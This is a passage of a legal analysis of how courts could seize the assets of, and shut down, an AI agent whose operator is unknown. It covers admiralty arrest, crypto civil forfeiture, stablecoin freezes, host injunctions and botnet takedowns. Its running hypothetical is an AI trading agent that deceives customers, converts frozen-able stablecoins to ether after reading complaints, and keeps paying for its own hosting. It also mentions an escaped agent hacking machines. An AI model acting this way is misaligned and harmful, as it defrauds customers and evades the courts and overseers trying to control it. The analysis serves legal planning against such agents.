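A surgical robot is an expensive machine that a court could sell. Loy argues that a robot lawyer consists only of ones and zeros and has no inherent value, so the lien should attach to its profits or revenue. This has a precedent in shipping, where a lien on a ship can extend to its freight, the money it earns by carrying cargo. But Loy is wrong to assume that software is never worth anything, since companies pay large sums for programs that competitors can't copy. The example agent's model has little resale value because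 anyone can already download it, not because it is software.

Loy also points to the US Anticybersquatting Consumer Protection Act of 1999, which lets a trademark owner sue a domain name in rem if the person who registered it cannot be found. The court can cancel the name or transfer it to the trademark owner, but it can't award damages. Loy would allow damages in cases against AI.

The act works because a company keeps the register of domain names and will obey a court order to change it. A token controlled by its issuer is similar because the issuer can block it. No one can block ether this way, so a court would have no one to order, even if the act also allowed damages.

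Alexander and colleagues argue that one cannot infer anything about a thing's agency from an in rem case against it. Courts have heard cases such as *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* without thinking that the wine had rights or duties. They argue that in modern law the procedure lets a court settle the rights of people who are absent or unknown.

They are right that no one needs to treat an AI agent as a person in order to seize its assets. But their account fits the English theory better than the American one, because American law held the *China* liable even though its owners had done nothing wrong. US law can therefore hold a thing liable for a loss without recognizing it as an agent. A claimant in Utah, where courts are barred from recognizing AI personhood, would still be wise to describe the case as a dispute over rights in ether, not an agent's guilt.

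### The four premises applied to an AI agent

Arresting a ship is useful to a claimant because the ship caused the harm, is worth money and can be in only one place. With an AI agent, different things have these qualities.

| | Can it answer without an owner's fault? | Does custody give the court power? | Does seizure give notice? | Does a sale clear title? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Only if a statute creates a lien | Yes, if someone can block or transfer them | Probably, if the owner watches the address | Yes, but the buyer also needs a transfer |
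| Private key | It has no value apart from the assets | Only if nobody else uses a copy first | Not if officials only copy it | No, because a key is not title |
| Machine | Possibly, at the host's expense | Yes | Yes for the host, perhaps not for the launcher | Yes, for the hardware |
| Model's files | Possibly, but they may be worthless | No, if other copies exist | Not if other copies keep running | Only for the seized copy |

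Tokens such as the agent's ether are worth the most, but the agent's software caused the customers' losses. The ether is more like the cargo of the *Malek Adhel*, which the owners got back. Customers who can trace their money into the ether have a property claim to it, so they don't need to treat it as guilty. A lien would mainly help customers who can't trace their money.

Admiralty procedure already covers intangible property. Under Rule C, the clerk issues a summons requiring whoever controls the property to explain why they should not deposit it with the court. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of New York's *Admiralty Rules* (2023) give that person 14 days to respond and treat the property as arrested once the warrant has been served. A trading service that holds an agent's balance could comply by paying it to the court. But if the agent holds ether at its own address,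 the summons would have to go to the agent, which could then send the ether elsewhere. Government lawyers face the same difficulty in civil forfeiture, the in rem procedure they already use against crypto.

Selling ether early would also be harder to justify than selling a ship early, because ether doesn't rot and is cheap to keep. It can lose a third of its value in a month, but a court would have to decide that a falling price counts as deterioration.

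A private key is information, so officials can seize it only by taking the device that stores it or by copying it. Either way, they do not have secure custody of the assets until they use the key to move them to an address of their own. Auctioning the key would make no sense, because the buyer could not be sure who else had it and would get control of the assets without necessarily getting title.

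**The machine** that runs the agent is the most like a ship, because a marshal can find it, put a notice on it and take it away. But it belongs to a hosting company that may have known nothing about the agent. The US Supreme Court held in 1901, in a case that Cremean cites, that a ship can be liable for the negligence of anyone lawfully in possession of it, including someone who has chartered it. By analogy, a rented server could be liable for what its customer did with it.

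There are good reasons not to extend the rule this far. A shipowner usually knows who is chartering the ship and can ask for insurance, whereas a hosting company may rent one machine to many strangers at once. Seizing the machine to stop the agent could also cut off a hospital's access to its records. A server might sell for only $20,000, and switching it off to move it could destroy the only copy of the sealed key.

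Rule E offers a better way to deal with the machine. If taking possession is impracticable, the marshal can post the papers on the property and leave a copy with whoever has it. The court can then order that person to preserve the property and not remove it. The hosting company would keep the machine running so that the key isn't lost, but could not erase the machine or rent it to anyone else. However, the agent may still be able to transfer its ether while the machine is running.

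**The model's files** are hard to hold in custody because they can be copied. When the marshal seizes the *China*, it can't sail, and there is no other *China*. But thousands of people may lawfully have identical copies of an open-weight model. Arresting the copy on the agent's machine would not stop the others, and a buyer of that copy would get something that is free online. The files would be a better target if a company had trained the model privately and no other copy had leaked. Even then, a buyer would want proof that the seller had deleted every backup.

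### An arrest statute for the example agent

Suppose Congress created a lien on an AI agent's assets for losses the agent causes and let victims enforce the lien under Rule C. The customers could then name the assets as defendants without finding the launcher or proving the launcher's fault. They would serve the warrant on the trading service and the stablecoin issuer and send notice through the agent's customer chat.

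To get the money back, the launcher would have to file a sworn statement of their interest in it. Rule C lets a lawyer file for someone else, but the lawyer must state their authority to do so. An AI agent could hire a lawyer online, but it couldn't give the lawyer that authority, because it can't own the assets and so has no interest to defend. Rule E lets the launcher limit their appearance to defending the arrested assets, without exposing themselves to other claims that the court could not otherwise hear against them. That reduces the risk of appearing, but a launcher who feared prosecution would probably still stay away.

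If nobody appeared, the court could collect the $0.3 million at the trading service and the $1.2 million in stablecoins, provided the issuer agreed to pay the court or the law required it to. After $100,000 in costs, the customers would share $1.4 million, or about 47 cents for each dollar they lost. The ether would stay where it was unless somebody could sign a transfer.

Arrest would not stop the agent either. Seizing a ship takes away its value and its ability to do more harm, but the agent could still spend its ether.

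Congress would also have to decide how the agent's customers rank against its suppliers. Collision victims, such as the owner of a pier hit by a ship, get a high rank and never chose to deal with the ship, whereas the agent's customers chose to trade with the agent. Customers the agent deceived still have a good case for the same high rank. Customers it simply owes money are more like a ship's fuel supplier, who ranks lower, as is a hosting company with an unpaid bill.

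The lien should not follow the ether as a maritime lien follows a ship. A ship has a name and a history that a buyer can investigate, and a buyer who pays millions has reason to do so. Ether changes hands constantly. If the agent paid $40 in ether to a translator who knew nothing about the fraud, a lien that followed the payment could let customers reclaim it months later, and anyone who accepted ether would face the same risk. A workable statute would end the lien when the ether reached someone who gave value for it in good faith, but the agent could then defeat the lien by spending the ether before anyone seized it.

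## Seizing crypto assets when no defendant appears

Congress has not written an arrest statute for AI agents, but federal prosecutors already use civil forfeiture against crypto. They ask a court to give the government title to property connected with a crime. The case is in rem, meaning against the property itself, so the government doesn't have to convict anyone or even know who committed the crime. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint for Forfeiture in Rem* in a 2024 case names 2,546,415.01 USDT, Tether's dollar stablecoin, as the defendant.

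To seize assets without a defendant, prosecutors still have to show that somebody committed a crime, and they need someone who can hand over the property. These requirements make the procedure less suited to an agent with no owner than it first appears.

### From complaint to payment

Prosecutors in Brooklyn used this procedure in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint in Rem* (2025) to sue about 127,271 bitcoin, then worth about $15 billion. They allege that Chen Zhi, chairman of the Cambodian conglomerate Prince Group, ran compounds where captive workers cheated people around the world with fake crypto investments. Baker McKenzie's *Department of Justice Seizes About 15 Billion in Bitcoin* (2025) calls the case the largest forfeiture action in the department's history.

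The government must first connect the property to an offence. The main statute, 18 U.S.C. § 981, covers the proceeds of certain crimes, including wire fraud, and property involved in money laundering. It also covers whatever a criminal buys or exchanges with that property, so swapping stolen stablecoins for ether does not end the government's claim. Prosecutors need only prove the connection on the balance of probabilities. In Chen's case, FBI analysts sorted 25 bitcoin addresses into 13 clusters by where their money came from. They traced nearly half of the bitcoin through three sets of transactions. In one set, someone split funds among 22 addresses, then recombined them at a single address.

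A civil forfeiture case against the example agent's assets could fail at this step. Selling leveraged trades without registering does not appear to be one of the crimes whose proceeds § 981 covers, so prosecutors would probably have to show wire fraud. Wire fraud requires an intent to defraud, and software can't commit a crime, so a person must have had that intent. If the launcher designed the agent to deceive customers, the government can take the money without learning the launcher's name. If a careful launcher's weather-forecasting agent began to mislead people on its own, nobody may have committed a crime, in which case civil forfeiture would not be available.

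Prosecutors don't have to say where a bitcoin is, because Supplemental Rule G, which sets the procedure for federal forfeiture cases, requires a complaint to give the location only of tangible property. In a Georgia complaint, the U.S. Department of Justice (2024) said only that "The Defendant Property is not tangible." Under 28 U.S.C. § 1355, prosecutors can file in any district where some of the conduct behind the forfeiture took place. Appeals courts have disagreed about whether a US court also needs some control over property abroad before it can hear the case. For the example agent, having defrauded customers in the district should be enough.

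The next step is a warrant to arrest the property. The court clerk issues it if the government already has the property. Otherwise a judge must find probable cause, unless a court order already prevents anyone from moving the property.

The government then usually publishes notice of the case on an official website for at least 30 consecutive days. It must also write to anyone who reasonably appears to have a claim. For the example agent, this would include any customers investigators can identify from their payments.

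Someone who wants the property back must file a claim. If they received no direct notice, the deadline is normally 60 days after the notice first appears online. They have to identify themselves, state their interest in the property and sign under penalty of perjury, and the government can question them about their connection to it. The person who launched the agent could hardly do this without confessing. A judge can also reject a claim from someone who is deliberately avoiding US prosecution.

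A claimant also needs standing, which here means an ownership interest in the specific property seized. The forfeiture statute excludes people who are merely owed money. A deceived customer who can trace a payment into the agent's ether may therefore contest the case, but a customer who is owed $5,000 by the agent for a winning trade may not. Standing is in dispute in the bitcoin case. Cambodia detained Chen and sent him to China in January 2026, according to ICIJ's *Questions swirl around US plans for record 15B Prince Group crypto seizure*. In March, Chen's lawyers asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that the government had not linked the bitcoin to any crime. Prosecutors replied that Chen lacked standing, as Bloomberg Government's *US’s Mysterious $15 Billion Crypto Haul Faces Questions in Court* reports.

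If nobody files a valid claim, the government can ask for a default judgment. The judge checks the notice and the facts in the complaint, and the judgment then ends everyone's interest in the property.

Forfeiture makes the government the owner of the assets, and victims must then ask the Justice Department for remission, a payment it can make from forfeited property. They have to document a financial loss that the crime directly caused. The department does not cover interest or lost profits, and if there isn't enough money, victims normally share it in proportion to their losses. In November 2026, a federal judge in northern New York ordered the forfeiture of $674,469.58 in crypto from an investment scam, and victims could seek their money only after that order, according to CoinLab's *US court forfeits $674K in crypto tied to investment scam* (2026).

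Remission has a large advantage over a constructive trust for the example agent's customers because it is open to anyone who lost money to the same fraud, even those who can't trace their own money into what the agent still holds. The disadvantage is that the department decides who gets paid, and courts rarely review its decisions.

### Constitutional limits

The Eighth Amendment prohibits excessive fines. In *Austin v. United States* (1993), the Supreme Court applied this ban to civil forfeitures that are at least partly punishment. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), it held that a forfeiture is excessive if it is grossly disproportionate to the offence, so the government could not keep all of the $357,144 that a traveller had tried to take out of the country without reporting it.

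These cases would rarely help an agent's launcher. Taking $1.5 million from an agent that cost its customers $3.0 million is not disproportionate, and appeals courts generally don't treat the loss of criminal proceeds as a punishment. The launcher would have a better argument if prosecutors tried to take everything from an agent that had mixed $1.5 million of honest earnings with $20,000 from a fraud. But under the statute, a claimant must raise and prove this objection, so if nobody appears, the judge may never consider it.

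In *Culley v. Marshall* (2024), two women in Alabama had lent their cars to other people, and police seized the cars after finding drugs. The owners wanted an early hearing on whether the police could keep the cars while the forfeiture cases went on. The Supreme Court held, 6 to 3, that the Constitution requires a timely forfeiture hearing but not a separate one before it. A launcher whose tokens the government has seized therefore has no constitutional right to an early hearing on whether the government can keep them during the case, even if their price is falling.

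Several Supreme Court justices have doubts about modern civil forfeiture. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote in 2017 that early American forfeiture laws were narrower, and that courts often justified them as necessary because the wrongdoer was overseas and out of reach. That justification fits an ownerless agent's assets much better than it fits a borrowed car used in a crime. If the Court restricts civil forfeiture, cases in which nobody can find the wrongdoer are among the most likely to survive.

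### Custodians and token issuers

A judgment gives the government title to crypto, but somebody still has to move it. *Crypto Money Laundering* (Jiang, 2026) argues that the main weakness of anti-money-laundering law is its reliance on trusted intermediaries, which the crypto industry was built to avoid. Jiang adds that decentralization is a matter of degree and that arguably only Bitcoin is close to fully decentralized. Many projects that call themselves decentralized have people who could obey a court order.

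Crypto assets are easiest to seize when a custodian holds them. In February 2025, federal prosecutors in Massachusetts filed a *Verified Complaint for Forfeiture in Rem* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2025) against about 7.24 bitcoin and other crypto that officials had seized from an account at Binance, a large crypto exchange. Bitcoin has no issuer, but officials could still seize it because Binance controlled the keys.

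Criminals often use such services because they eventually want ordinary money. Jiang cites an estimate that centralized exchanges handle about 60 percent of laundered crypto. An agent that pays for its computers in crypto has less reason to use an exchange, so investigators can't count on the example agent's ether reaching a business that obeys court orders.

The GENIUS Act, which takes effect by January 18, 2027 at the latest, will require stablecoin issuers to be technically able to carry out lawful orders, and to comply with them. A lawful order must come from a court or an authorized federal agency under federal law and must identify the coins or accounts with reasonable particularity. It can require the issuer to seize, freeze or destroy coins, or block their transfer. US trading services may not offer a foreign issuer's stablecoin unless that issuer can and will comply too.

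The duty may not help customers who sue on their own. If a state court freezes the agent's stablecoins under state law, its order may not meet the federal definition, and whether the issuer cooperates could then depend on other law or the issuer's own policy. Freezing $1.2 million keeps the agent from spending it but does not pay anyone, and the definition does not mention creating new coins for a victim.

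### How frozen stablecoins get back to victims

A theft from Binance on October 29, 2026 has tested both steps. Hackers took about $6.34 billion in crypto, and US investigators attribute the theft to North Korea. Three days after the theft, *How Circle and Tether Froze Billions From the Binance Hack* (Chowdhary, 2026) reported that Circle had frozen $823 million of its stablecoin, USDC, and that Tether had frozen more than 1.5 billion of its own, USDT. Ari Redbord of TRM Labs, a crypto-tracing firm, said issuers had blocked about $2.4 billion within roughly the first hour (EconoTimes, *Tether and Circle Froze About $2.4 Billion in Binance Theft Funds*, 2026).

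On November 23 the government asked a court for title to more than $1.1 billion of the stolen crypto. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026) says the government had by then helped freeze, seize or return more than $2.9 billion. That is less than half of what the hackers took. Bureaucracy Times' *DOJ Seeks $1.17 Billion in Stolen Cryptocurrency* (2026) points out that the department has not said how much has gone back to Binance.

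The tokens in the forfeiture case are still at the hackers' addresses. Circle can block those addresses but cannot move the tokens out of them, according to *Circle Could Mint $1.17B in USDC After Binance Hack* (2026). The government and Circle have therefore agreed on a substitute:

1. Circle keeps the addresses blocked, and a court order prohibits any transfer.
2. Prosecutors ask the court to forfeit the tokens.
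3. If they win, Circle creates replacement tokens for the government.
4. The government can then use the replacements to compensate the victim.

The old tokens must never become usable again, because Circle would then owe two dollars for every dollar backing them. Tether's software on Ethereum goes further and lets the company destroy tokens at a blocked address before it issues new ones. An issuer can also pay in dollars. In another forfeiture complaint, the U.S. Department of Justice describes receiving the dollar value of frozen USDC in October 2023, after a judge issued a seizure warrant.

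The Binance case also shows that an issuer can face more than one court. CoinLab's *Abu Dhabi court* (2026) reports that Binance obtained an order in Abu Dhabi requiring 18 firms, including Circle, to keep the stolen tokens frozen, and that the court set a further hearing for December 1. Binance wants the tokens back, while US prosecutors want title for the government, which would then decide what to pay Binance. Circle says a freeze does not determine who owns the tokens, according to Thompson's *DOJ Seeks Forfeiture of $1.1B in USDC Tied to Binance Hack* (2026). If customers in several countries had lost money to the example agent, its stablecoin issuer could receive similarly conflicting demands.

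Thompson also cites an estimate by Elliptic, another tracing firm, that $2.35 billion remained in wallets linked to the theft. Investigators can watch this money on the ledger, but no issuer or custodian has handed it over.

### How officials have obtained private keys

To seize bitcoin or ether that no custodian holds, officials need a signature from the private key, and they have often managed to get one. Jiang notes that the US government seized more than 144,000 bitcoin when it shut down Silk Road, an online drug market. Police in the United Kingdom seized bitcoin from Zhimin Qian, who had run an investment fraud in China. The UK holds 61,245 bitcoin from that case, worth $5.1 billion in October 2026, according to *The UK Government Holds 61,245 Seized Bitcoin* (Daodu, 2026).

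| Case | Bitcoin | How officials obtained the key |
|---|---|---|
| Silk Road, 2013 | More than 144,000 | FBI agents took the operator's laptop while it was open and unlocked |
| Qian, from 2018 | 61,245 | Police seized digital devices in searches |
| Colonial Pipeline ransom, 2021 | 63.7 | The FBI had the key but did not explain how |
| Theft from Silk Road, 2021 | About 50,700 | Agents searched the thief's house and found a small computer in a popcorn tin |
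| Theft from Bitfinex, 2022 | About 94,600 | Agents decrypted a file of keys in a suspect's online storage |
| Prince Group, 2025 | About 127,271 | The government has not explained |

In the cases where it is known how officers got the key, a person had kept it somewhere that officers could search. Investigators therefore have a good reason to look for the example agent's launcher, even if they expect no money from them, because the launcher may have lied about sealing the key. If the launcher did seal it, a search of their house will not turn it up, and seizing the machine is not supposed to reveal it either.

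The Prince Group case is the most puzzling. In the complaint, prosecutors say only that all of the bitcoin later moved to other addresses and is now in US custody. According to The Edge Singapore, the government says Chen personally kept the keys to the 25 wallets. Chen's lawyers accuse the government of "hiding" how it got the bitcoin, and his spokesperson says the real question is who hacked the wallets of Lubian, a bitcoin mining business, in December 2020. Prosecutors link Lubian to some of the same addresses.

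Security researchers have connected those wallets to a flaw in how their software chose random numbers. The flaw left so few possible keys that a computer could try them all. If this explanation is right, somebody obtained the keys without help from Chen or anyone else who had them. An enforcer might be able to recover a sealed key the same way if it was generated from similarly weak random numbers. Investigators should therefore have an expert check the published code for such a mistake before giving up on the example agent's ether. If the key was generated properly, it has far too many possible values for anyone to guess.

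The government still faces risks after a successful seizure. By late November 2026, with bitcoin near $60,000, the Prince Group coins had lost roughly half their value since the case began. Officials who hold a key can also misuse it. Daodu reports that a British officer went to prison for stealing 50 seized bitcoin.

### Taking native assets without the key

No court is known to have taken bitcoin or ether from an ordinary address without a signature from its private key. In the closest cases, people changed the software that controlled the assets. In February 2023, the English High Court ordered Oasis, a crypto service, to retrieve about $225 million in assets that a hacker had placed in its smart contracts. Oasis could do this without the hacker's key because a group of keyholders could change how the contracts worked. The assets were tokens that represented ether on deposit, but a court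 could use the same method with an agent that kept ether itself in an upgradeable smart contract.

The operators of a whole blockchain can sometimes freeze and move assets without the holder's consent. In May 2025, a hacker stole more than $200 million from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain. The businesses that process Sui's transactions refused to handle transfers from the hacker's addresses, then voted for a software change that moved about $160 million out of those addresses. Ethereum's users made a similar change in 2016 but have not done so since.

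Neither method is realistic for the example agent, because its ether is not in a contract that anyone could update and $1.5 million is too little to justify changing the ledger.

### Lawsuits against unknown people

Customers can go to court without waiting for a prosecutor. English courts let a claimant sue "persons unknown" and can issue a freezing order, which forbids them to move their assets. A judge can grant one before the defendant knows about the case, but the claimant normally has to promise to compensate anyone the order wrongly harms. The order applies to people, not to the crypto itself. It works in practice because third parties, such as trading services, can be in contempt of court if they knowingly help someone break it.

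English judges have also had to decide where crypto is located, and in several early decisions they placed it where its owner lives. This approach works for a claimant in London who says the stolen coins still belong to them, but it works badly when the crypto's only likely owner is the unknown person who launched the agent.

Fabrizio D'Aloia's case shows the strengths and limits of suing unknown people. D'Aloia lost about £2.5 million in crypto to a fake online broker. In June 2022, a High Court judge let him serve the papers by email and by sending a non-fungible token (NFT), a unique token that can carry or link to documents, to two wallet addresses the fraudsters had used. The judge also found it arguable that the exchanges that received his crypto held it on constructive trust for him. At the 2024 trial of his claim against one of them, Bitkub, the court accepted that USDT was property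 and that a victim could in principle trace it. But D'Aloia lost because he could not prove that any of his USDT had reached the Bitkub account.

A New York court allowed a similar method of service the same month, in *LCX AG v. John Does*. Hackers had stolen nearly $8 million from LCX, a trading service in Liechtenstein, and about $1.3 million in USDC had ended up at one Ethereum address. LCX's lawyers sent that address a token with a link to the court papers. Circle also froze the USDC on the court's order, so whoever controlled the address could not respond to the notice by moving the money.

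A claimant could also send the example agent a token, but a response, like one from its customer chat, would not show that a human had read the papers. English law also limits claims against unnamed defendants. In *Cameron v Liverpool Victoria* (2019), the UK Supreme Court refused to let a claimant sue an unnamed hit-and-run driver whom nobody could identify or reach with the papers. If the agent's key is truly sealed, an order against "the persons who control this address" may not describe anyone, so the claimant should at least add the people who launched the agent to the description.

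US federal courts are less willing to freeze assets before judgment. In *Grupo Mexicano de Desarrollo v. Alliance Bond Fund* (1999), the Supreme Court held that they cannot do so merely to protect an ordinary claim for money. A claimant who asserts a right to particular assets, such as a constructive trust over traceable ether, can still ask for a freeze. So customers whom the example agent deceived have a better chance of an early freeze than customers it only failed to pay.

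### The UK's power to destroy crypto

Since April 2024, crypto-specific amendments to the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002 have let police in the United Kingdom seize a device or a written note that may give access to crypto they suspect is connected to crime. Officers can transfer the crypto to a wallet they control and ask a magistrates' court to forfeit it. They don't have to arrest or prosecute anyone. The court can also freeze a wallet that a crypto business with UK connections runs for a customer. Owners and victims can apply to have crypto released to them.

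A court can order the police to destroy crypto if there is no reasonably practicable way to sell it, or if a sale would be against the public interest because the coins would probably help criminals once they were back in circulation. The obvious candidates are coins designed to hide who is paying whom. An official would still need the agent's key to destroy its ether, because that means sending the ether to an address for which nobody has a key. Destroying the ether would also leave the example agent's customers with nothing.

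The UK's largest seizure also shows that courts may still have to decide who owns the assets after officials seize them. Qian's bitcoin rose sharply in value after the fraud. If her victims own the bitcoin, they should gain from the increase, but if they are only owed what they lost, the state could keep the rest. Daodu reports that on October 12, 2026, a UK court held that Chinese law determines the victims' rights. The police had taken most of the bitcoin years earlier.

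### What the example agent's customers could recover

Suppose prosecutors can show that whoever launched the example agent committed wire fraud. They get a warrant for the $0.3 million at the custodial trading service, and the stablecoin issuer freezes the $1.2 million at the agent's address. Nobody files a claim, the court enters a default judgment, and the issuer creates replacement tokens for the government. The government then has $1.5 million for customers who lost $3.0 million, so a customer who lost $10,000 would receive about $5,000 before costs.

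This assumes that the agent does nothing before the freeze, but it can exchange stablecoin for ether in minutes on a decentralized exchange. If it exchanges 80 percent, the government can reach only the remaining $0.24 million in stablecoin and the custodial balance. Together these come to $0.54 million, or 18 percent of the loss, and the same customer would get about $1,800. In general, the reachable sum in millions of dollars is 0.3 + 1.2 × (1 − *c*), where *c* is the share of the stablecoin that the agent converts before the freeze.

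| Stablecoin converted before the freeze | Reachable | Share of the customers' loss | Ether out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.50 million | 50 percent | $1.50 million |
| 50 percent | $0.90 million | 30 percent | $2.10 million |
| 80 percent | $0.54 million | 18 percent | $2.46 million |
| All | $0.30 million | 10 percent | $2.70 million |

If the agent also withdraws its balance from the trading service, the customers get nothing.

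The issuers would probably act more slowly here than they did after the Binance theft. Binance is one of the world's largest crypto businesses, and the theft was too big to overlook. The example agent's customers each lost a modest sum, and they might take weeks to realize that the agent had cheated them and not just made bad trades. Meanwhile, the agent could read their complaints in its customer chat and start exchanging its stablecoin for ether. Freezing the stablecoin after the exchange would mostly hurt whoever had accepted it, probably in good faith.

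Prosecutors should still include the ether in their case. Under § 981, the government's title dates back to the crime, so a hacker who later extracted the key would not become the owner, though an innocent buyer could be protected. Trading services that know about the claim would also have good reason to refuse the ether. If investigators later found a backup of the key or a flaw in the hardware, they could move the ether at once and add as much as $2.46 million to the customers' fund in the 80 percent case. Until someone obtains the key, only the agent can move the ether.

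## Stopping software whose operator is unknown

Taking an AI agent's money does not necessarily stop it. A court that collected the example agent's stablecoin and custodial balance would leave it with $1.5 million in ether to spend on computers. If the agent spent $500 a day and earned nothing, the ether would last more than eight years.

An agent that is losing money can keep running for *S* / (*C* − *R*) days, where *S* is the savings nobody has seized, *C* is its daily cost and *R* is its daily revenue. Seizing savings shortens that time. An agent whose only asset is $10,000 at a trading service might stop when its next hosting bill falls due if that money is seized. But if daily revenue at least equals daily cost, the agent may keep running even after all its savings are seized, because new customers pay for the computers. To protect those customers, a court has to stop the software as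 well as seize the money.

### What a running agent depends on

An agent needs several services, and a different business may supply each one.

| What the agent needs | Who could receive an order | Why the order might fail |
|---|---|---|
| An AI model | A company that runs the model as a paid service | The agent has its own copy of an open-weight model |
| Computers | The hosting company or the machine's owner | Other copies are running elsewhere |
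| Network access | Internet providers and domain registrars | The agent moves to another provider or address |
| Transaction processing | Validators, who check transactions and add them to the ledger | Other validators accept the agent's transactions |
| A place to exchange coins | Custodial trading services | The agent uses a decentralized exchange |

No company can withdraw the example agent's model, because the agent runs its own copy. It can also pay for computers directly in ether, so closing its trading account would not stop it. The computers it rents are therefore the best target.

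An agent might avoid large hosting companies that readily obey court orders, and price would not discourage it. Allen and colleagues report that Akash, a network of independently owned computers, claimed average savings of 70 to 85 percent compared with Amazon's cloud service. The main disadvantage is slow communication between machines, which matters little to an agent that can run on a single machine.

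### Injunctions and the companies that serve an operator

A US court can issue an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it, even when every defendant is unknown. In 2025, Google sued 25 unnamed people over BadBox 2.0, a network of more than ten million infected devices. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2025) records that Google was likely to win and faced harm that money could not repair. The judge allowed Google to notify the defendants by email and on a website.

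The harder question is whether the order binds a hosting company that nobody has sued. Under Federal Rule 65(d)(2) (*Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies*), an injunction binds the parties, their employees and agents, and others "in active concert or participation" with them, provided each has actual notice of the order. In *Regal Knitwear v. NLRB* (1945, OpenJurist), the Supreme Court held that an injunction cannot punish people who act independently and have had no chance to defend their rights.

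Merely leaving something online may not be active participation. In *Blockowicz v. Williams*, a family won an injunction against two people who had defamed them. All but one website removed the posts, and a federal appeals court refused to enforce the injunction against that site's host and manager. According to FindLaw's *Blockowicz v. Williams* (2010), the host and manager had done nothing relevant since accepting the defendants as users, which was before the injunction.

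A company that keeps supplying a service is in a weaker position. LexPlug's *Arista Records, LLC v. Tkach* summarizes a 2015 case about copycat sites that appeared after record companies shut down the music site Grooveshark. The court held that a service provider is in active concert if it knows about an injunction and directly helps someone violate it. It did not matter that the service was automated or that the provider did not want to help. The example agent's host supplies computing power every hour, so it is more like this provider than the website in *Blockowicz*.

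Courts differ on whether an order should name service providers. The copyright injunction in *United King v Israel tv* (2022) covered third parties providing services used in the defendants' operations. In *McGraw Hill LLC v. Doe 1* (2020), Judge Lewis Liman removed similar wording from an order against textbook sellers. He reasoned that the rule on injunctions already bound providers in active concert with the sellers, and that the wording would bind any other providers without a hearing. His approach is safer for bystanders, but it leaves a hosting company to guess whether it must act.

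Rule 65 also has a more basic gap for ownerless agents, because a host can be in active concert only with someone the injunction binds. If the example agent's launcher is hiding and still takes profits, the host is helping that person break the order. But if the launcher is dead, or sealed the key and abandoned the agent, perhaps nobody is breaking the order, since the host is helping only software, which cannot be a party.

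### The All Writs Act

The All Writs Act may fill this gap. It lets federal courts issue orders that are "necessary or appropriate in aid of their respective jurisdictions", including orders to people who have done nothing wrong. In *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977), the Supreme Court upheld an order that made a telephone company help the FBI record the numbers dialled from two lines. The Court reasoned that the company was closely connected to the matter, the work was easy and paid, and the FBI could not have done it alone.

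In 2016, a federal magistrate judge in Brooklyn refused to order Apple to unlock a drug dealer's iPhone, partly because Congress had considered giving courts that power and had not done so. The example agent's host resembles the telephone company more than Apple, because disconnecting one rented machine is a much smaller burden than defeating a phone's security, and hosts do it routinely when customers stop paying.

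A claimant can use the act only to support an existing proceeding that the host could otherwise frustrate. A forfeiture case against the ether could qualify. In forfeiture cases, judges also have a more specific power under 18 U.S.C. § 983(j), which lets them take "any other action" to preserve property that the government wants to forfeit. Prosecutors could argue that unless the host disconnects the agent, it will spend the ether, but they would still have to connect the ether to a crime.

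In the BadBox case, Google relied on both Rule 65 and the All Writs Act, but the order let it serve hosts with a document "requesting" their best efforts to block traffic, disable servers and save records that could identify the operators. Hosts were also to avoid warning the operators. Given this wording, a host would probably not be in contempt merely for declining. Court-approved takedowns often work because companies choose to cooperate.

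### Warrants to search computers remotely

A search warrant needs no defendant. Officers have to show probable cause that a particular place contains evidence of a crime or property connected with one. Magistrate judges could once issue warrants mainly for places in their own district, which was little use when nobody knew where a computer was. Since December 2016, Federal Criminal Rule 41(b)(6) has let them authorize remote searches outside the district in two situations:

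- Someone has used technology to conceal where the computer or information is.
- The investigation concerns damage to computers through hacking, and the damaged machines are in five or more districts.

Officers must make reasonable efforts to give a copy of the warrant to the person whose property they searched.

If investigators know which company hosts the example agent, an ordinary warrant is enough. If the agent has hidden its location, the first part of the rule may apply. The hacking provision does not cover an agent on rented computers, but it could cover an escaped agent that had broken into machines around the country. A warrant does not give officers a technical way into protected hardware.

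| Power | What it requires when the operator is unknown | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Injunction under Rule 65 | Unnamed defendants, evidence against them and a serious attempt at notice | The host must be helping a person whom the order binds |
| All Writs Act | A case or order that the host could frustrate | The burden on the host must be reasonable |
| Remote warrant under Rule 41 | Probable cause, plus a hidden location or hacked computers in five districts | Officers still need a technical way in |

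### What happened to Coreflood

The closest examples of courts shutting down software run by unknown people are botnet cases. A botnet is a network of infected computers that criminals control remotely, usually through a command server that the computers contact for instructions.

The Coreflood malware recorded what people typed so that criminals could steal from their bank accounts. It had infected more than 2 million computers, according to the Justice Department's *Department of Justice Takes Action to Disable International Botnet*. In April 2011, the government sued 13 unidentified defendants, named as John Does, in Connecticut under statutes that allow injunctions against fraud and illegal interception of communications. The government seized five command servers, and Krebs on Security (2011) reports that a court also let it seize 29 domain names.

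The U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut's *Preliminary Injunction* (2011) describes how domain companies redirected the Coreflood botnet's traffic to a substitute server. When an infected computer requested instructions, the server sent a command for Coreflood to stop running. The order allowed these commands only to computers reasonably believed to be in the United States. Officials could keep each machine's network address, port and time of contact, but could not store or read anything else it sent.

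The defendants did not appear in court, although the government had emailed them the papers and posted copies online. The U.S. *Government's Supplemental Memorandum in Support of Preliminary Injunction* (2011) reports that the botnet shrank by nearly 90 percent in the United States and more than 75 percent abroad in less than two weeks. Prosecutors measured this by counting daily signals from infected machines, and did not know how many machines there were.

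The foreign figure matters because those computers received no stop commands. Coreflood could no longer update itself anywhere, so antivirus companies could catch up with it. Losing the command servers may have done more lasting damage to Coreflood than the stop commands, which worked only until a computer restarted. When the FBI turned off its server in June, Coreflood could run again on machines that still had it, but the criminals could not reach them. The Justice Department concluded in a US Attorney's report that the botnet "no longer posed a threat".

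Prosecutors used the same approach against the later botnets Gameover Zeus, Dridex and Kelihos, according to a 2017 U.S. Department of Justice filing.

### Glupteba's backup channel on the Bitcoin blockchain

The Glupteba botnet was harder to shut down. Google's *Complaint for Damages and Injunctive Relief* (2021) describes it as a network of more than a million computers and other devices that stole account information. Google filed the suit in New York against two Russians, Dmitry Starovikov and Alexander Filippov, and 15 unknown people.

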